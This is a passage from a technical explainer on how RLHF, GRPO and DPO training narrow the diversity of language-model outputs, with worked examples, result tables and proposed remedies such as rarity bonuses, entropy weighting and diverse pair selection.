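| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five jokes. For stories, readers noticed almost no difference until the request mentioned probabilities. Mentioning probabilities lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models, but asking the model to reason first avoided this.

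*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities. It asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. Adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage score from 92.8% to 87.2% with one prompt format and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% with another. A small Llama model improved with both formats, which doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that more capable models benefit more. Asking for a plain list is worth trying first, though adding probabilities may help with stories.

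The same request also helps diagnose lost diversity. After DPO, Tülu 3's poems scored 10.8% for diversity with the ordinary request and about 30% with the request for probabilities, two-thirds of the base model's score. Much of the variety was still in the model, though its default answers didn't show it. But someone who wants one story won't ask for five, so a developer would have to generate the list without displaying it and show each person a random item from it.

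### An objective that favours common answers

Training for the highest average reward can narrow a policy even if the judge is perfect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces this to how often each answer comes up. A common answer appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often than a rare answer that is just as good. If the policy has a separate logit for each answer, the logarithm of the ratio between answer 1's probability and answer 2's changes at the rate

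p₁ × A₁ − p₂ × A₂

where p is an answer's current probability and A is how far its reward exceeds the average.

Suppose two sound answers have probabilities of 50% and 30% and earn 1 point each, while a flawed answer has the remaining 20% and earns nothing. The sound answers have the same positive advantage, but training reinforces the more common one more strongly. When the flawed answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the more common sound answer is about 3.7 times as likely as the other, up from 1.7 times. The ratio then changes very slowly, because the average reward is close to 1 and the advantages are close to zero. The paper calls collapse inevitable, but in this example it would take a very long time. A KL penalty would also pull the two answers back towards their original ratio.

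The paper's remedy is to divide each answer's reward by the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. Suppose a model has to output either 1 or 2, and a group of eight answers contains six 1s and two 2s. If every valid answer gets a reward of 1, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing. After the division, each 1 gets 1.33 and each 2 gets 4, so their advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, and training makes 2 more likely.

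In a test on a grid with four equally good corners, ordinary GRPO settled on one corner, while the corrected version found all four. The improvement was smaller on a larger grid with 16 such corners.

This correction makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, which is risky if poor answers earn partial credit. A poor story worth 0.2 that appears once in a group of eight would score 1.6, while a good story worth 1 that fills the other seven places would score only 1.14 each time. The designer should therefore give unacceptable answers a reward of zero before dividing by each answer's share of the group. Someone also has to decide when two stories count as the same answer, which is much harder than checking whether two numbers match.

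### Cancelling the reference model's head start

The KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers at their original odds, so it preserves any imbalance in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with a bonus for rare answers. They set a quality threshold, find the most probable answer above it, and give every other answer above it the reward

reward of the most probable good answer + β × (log of its reference probability − log of this answer's)

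With β at 0.1, the three jokes from the earlier example receive bonuses of 0, 0.07 and 0.18. These small bonuses are exactly enough to make the jokes equally likely.

Ordinary training nearly always collapsed on the task of choosing 1 or 2 at random, but many runs with the bonus produced a nearly even split. The results were weaker when the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model. The average number of distinct answers per prompt was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO. With the bonus, it was 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of KL penalty, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO, and the bonus didn't restore it.

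The bonus can also make a model blander. It gives every answer above the threshold the same final probability, so an excellent story becomes no more likely than an adequate one. A high threshold reduces this problem. For the chat prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues set it near the top of each batch's scores.

Researchers disagree about whether a different KL penalty would solve the problem. The usual "reverse" version penalizes the policy for giving answers that are improbable under the reference model. A "forward" version penalizes it for abandoning answers that the reference model would give. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough reward gap overcomes the forward penalty too, even though that penalty seems safer for variety.

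Suppose the best strategy starts at 5% and β is 0.001. A reward lead of about 0.008 gives that strategy 99% of the probability under the reverse penalty, while the forward penalty requires a lead of about 0.095, more than ten times as large. But many rewards have even larger gaps.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the lost diversity to the reverse version, but its remedy is to build a target distribution over the sampled answers and train the policy to match it, rather than to use a forward penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues explain why the two approaches differ, so the proof about penalties doesn't rule out matching a target distribution.

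A designer can test whether the objective itself reduces diversity by training the same model, with the same settings, on a task where a program gives every valid answer the same reward, such as choosing between two numbers. If the policy still settles on one number, neither raters nor a judge can be responsible. Raising β on the real task is a less useful test because it also weakens the effects of a biased judge.

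### When the majority's preference takes over

Even a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly can produce a policy that ignores a minority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse.

Suppose 80% of readers prefer a sad ending to a story and 20% prefer a hopeful one, and the reference model writes both equally often. The exact solution raises the 4-to-1 preference to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, the model writes the sad ending 99.9999% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the same figure for an 80/20 split.

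Typicality bias would favour whichever ending the reference model already wrote most often, even if readers were evenly divided. Here the majority's choice wins, even if the reference model rarely wrote it. To tell the two causes apart, a designer can collect many ratings on a few prompts and compare the share of raters who prefer each kind of answer with the share of the model's answers of that kind.

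Slocum and colleagues' remedy separates the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards entropy, and the other charges the policy for answers that the reference model finds improbable. Ordinary training gives both parts the strength β. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, the entropy part has its own strength, written h here, and the exact solution becomes

final probability ∝ (reference probability)^(β/h) × e^(reward/h)

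For the two endings, with β at 0.1, different values of h give these results.

| Strength of the entropy part, h | Sad endings |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. A DPO model kept naming the doctor in its stories Amelia, and raising its temperature to 1.4 gave more varied names but also garbled text. Soft Preference Learning varied the names and other details with far less damage to the text. It did better than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Quality still fell when h was very high, and DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems.

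Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, restricted to answers that resemble natural language. The distance between a model's answers and the preferences in the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. They designed the method to reduce this distance, so the result doesn't show that people would like the answers better.

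Matching the split in preferences makes sense for matters of taste but not for errors. If 80% of raters notice that one of two drug doses is wrong, a model that matches their choices will give the wrong dose 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues also note that some disagreement between raters is noise, and in their tests a value of h between β and 1 worked best. A designer can use a gate for errors and apply the extra entropy only to the answers that pass it.

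### How training chooses its pairs

In a common form of DPO, developers sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and train the model to prefer the best to the worst. If the best answer is of the same kind on most prompts, the model is rarely trained to prefer good answers of other kinds.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how training chooses the pair. The method forms one pool of high-scoring answers and another of low-scoring ones. It uses the most unusual answer in the high pool as the chosen answer and the most typical answer in the low pool as the rejected one. In the lighthouse example, a well-written story about a property developer could be the chosen answer even if a story about a lonely keeper scored slightly higher. A weak story about a lonely keeper would be the rejected answer. A setting controls how wide the pools are,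 and wider pools give more variety but lower scores.

Lanchantin and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of the people it invented Astrid. A program checked only whether each answer had the required format. For each version of the model, they generated 10,000 answers and reported the number of different names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid answers. The last column converts that share into a count.

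| Training | Valid answers | Different values, share of valid answers | Different values, average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
| DPO, new pairs during training | 99.99% | 8.5% | 850 |
| Diverse method, fixed pairs | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,440 |
| Diverse method, new pairs during training | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

DPO with fixed pairs produced almost twice as many different values as the original model, because more than half of the original model's answers were invalid. It seems to reduce variety only when different values are measured as a share of valid answers. DPO with new pairs did reduce variety, since it produced fewer different values than the original model from more than twice as many valid answers. The diverse method did much better by both measures.

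In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With fairly wide pools, the method produced 74.6% more variety in wording than DPO, with a quality score 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned the word lists into full stories, the advantage in variety shrank to 15%, and the stories scored slightly lower on quality than those written from the original model's own lists. The variety measures count words, so they can't show whether the plots differed.

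To check whether pair selection is narrowing a model's range, a designer can sort the answers by kind and compare each kind's share of the good answers with its share of the chosen ones. If lonely lighthouse keepers appear in 40% of the good stories but 80% of the chosen ones, the selection is part of the cause. The designer can then favor unusual answers from the high-scoring pool, but this works only if the judge keeps flawed answers out of that pool, because garbled text is also unusual.

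### What remains for the flaw-oriented judge

With an accurate judge that only finds flaws, the exact solution keeps the sound answers at their original odds. False alarms on rare answers change those odds and introduce a new typicality bias. Suppose the judge deducts one point per flaw and wrongly reports a flaw in the rarest of the three jokes 35% of the time. That joke loses 0.35 points on average, so its share falls from 10% to 7% with β at 1, and to 0.3% with β at 0.1.

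Halving either the penalty or the false-alarm rate would raise the joke's share from 0.3% to 1.9% when β is 0.1. But halving the penalty would also halve the deduction for real flaws, so it is better to reduce the false alarms first.

An accurate flaw-finding judge may also narrow the output indirectly. The ideal result of pass/fail training is the reference model with the faulty answers filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model may be unable to represent that distribution. The paper makes a qualitative prediction that, with a small β, training will still push for answers that always pass, and that the policies that can achieve this tend to repeat a few safe answers.

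The results for the invented people offer some support for the prediction, because the format check tested only for flaws. DPO reduced the number of different values when it used new pairs, but not when it used fixed pairs. This fits the prediction, but small imbalances that grow when a model trains repeatedly on its own output could also explain it.

The Olmo study compares types of reward more directly, because its RL-Zero models all started from the same base model. Those trained on instruction-following kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those trained on code kept 88%. The paper attributes the greater loss to pass/fail tests of code. But rewards for following instructions also depend on meeting fixed requirements, so a focus on failures can't be the whole explanation.

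Comparisons of rewards for creative writing don't isolate flaws either. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes an analysis of two stories before choosing between them, and it agreed with professional screenwriters 68% of the time. A story model trained with it wrote better stories overall than the baselines, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. But the new reward model's analysis covers faults in coherence as well as originality and emotional engagement, and preferences between whole stories also mix faults and strengths.

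In a short-fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues, a fixed rubric with absolute scores reduced entropy more than comparisons between stories did. But both rewards could reflect merits as well as flaws, so the result doesn't show whether penalizing flaws more heavily reduces diversity.

### An experiment that would isolate the judge

None of these studies trains copies of the same model with a reward based on flaws only, merits only or a mixture, and then measures the diversity of each. Such an experiment could use short stories, with a list of flaws, such as contradictions and garbled sentences, and a list of merits, such as a surprising but fitting plot turn. A fourth training run would reuse the flaw list, with people correcting the judge's false alarms. The table gives the results expected from the exact solution.

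| Reward | Share of excellent stories | Variety among sound stories |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws only | Little change | Lower if the judge often marks down unusual stories |
| Merits only | Higher | Lower if β is small |
| Flaws and merits | Higher | Lower if β is small or false alarms are common |
| Flaws only, false alarms corrected | Little change | Little change |

If the first version loses variety and the fourth doesn't, false alarms are the cause. If both lose it, the cause is more likely the objective, its settings or the model's limits.

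All four versions should start from the same model and use the same prompts and judge. The researchers should compare them at the same distance from the reference model, because one reward may move the policy further than another. They should also train each version several times, since chance differences in early samples can grow. Readers who don't know which version wrote each story would then pick out the excellent stories and group the sound ones by plot.

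A designer who can't do these training runs can estimate part of the answer by sampling a few hundred stories per prompt from the reference model, scoring them under each reward, and weighting each story by e^(reward/β). The weighted shares of the different plots show what the reward itself favours. If those shares stay varied but the trained model's stories don't, the designer should look for the cause in the training rather than the judge.
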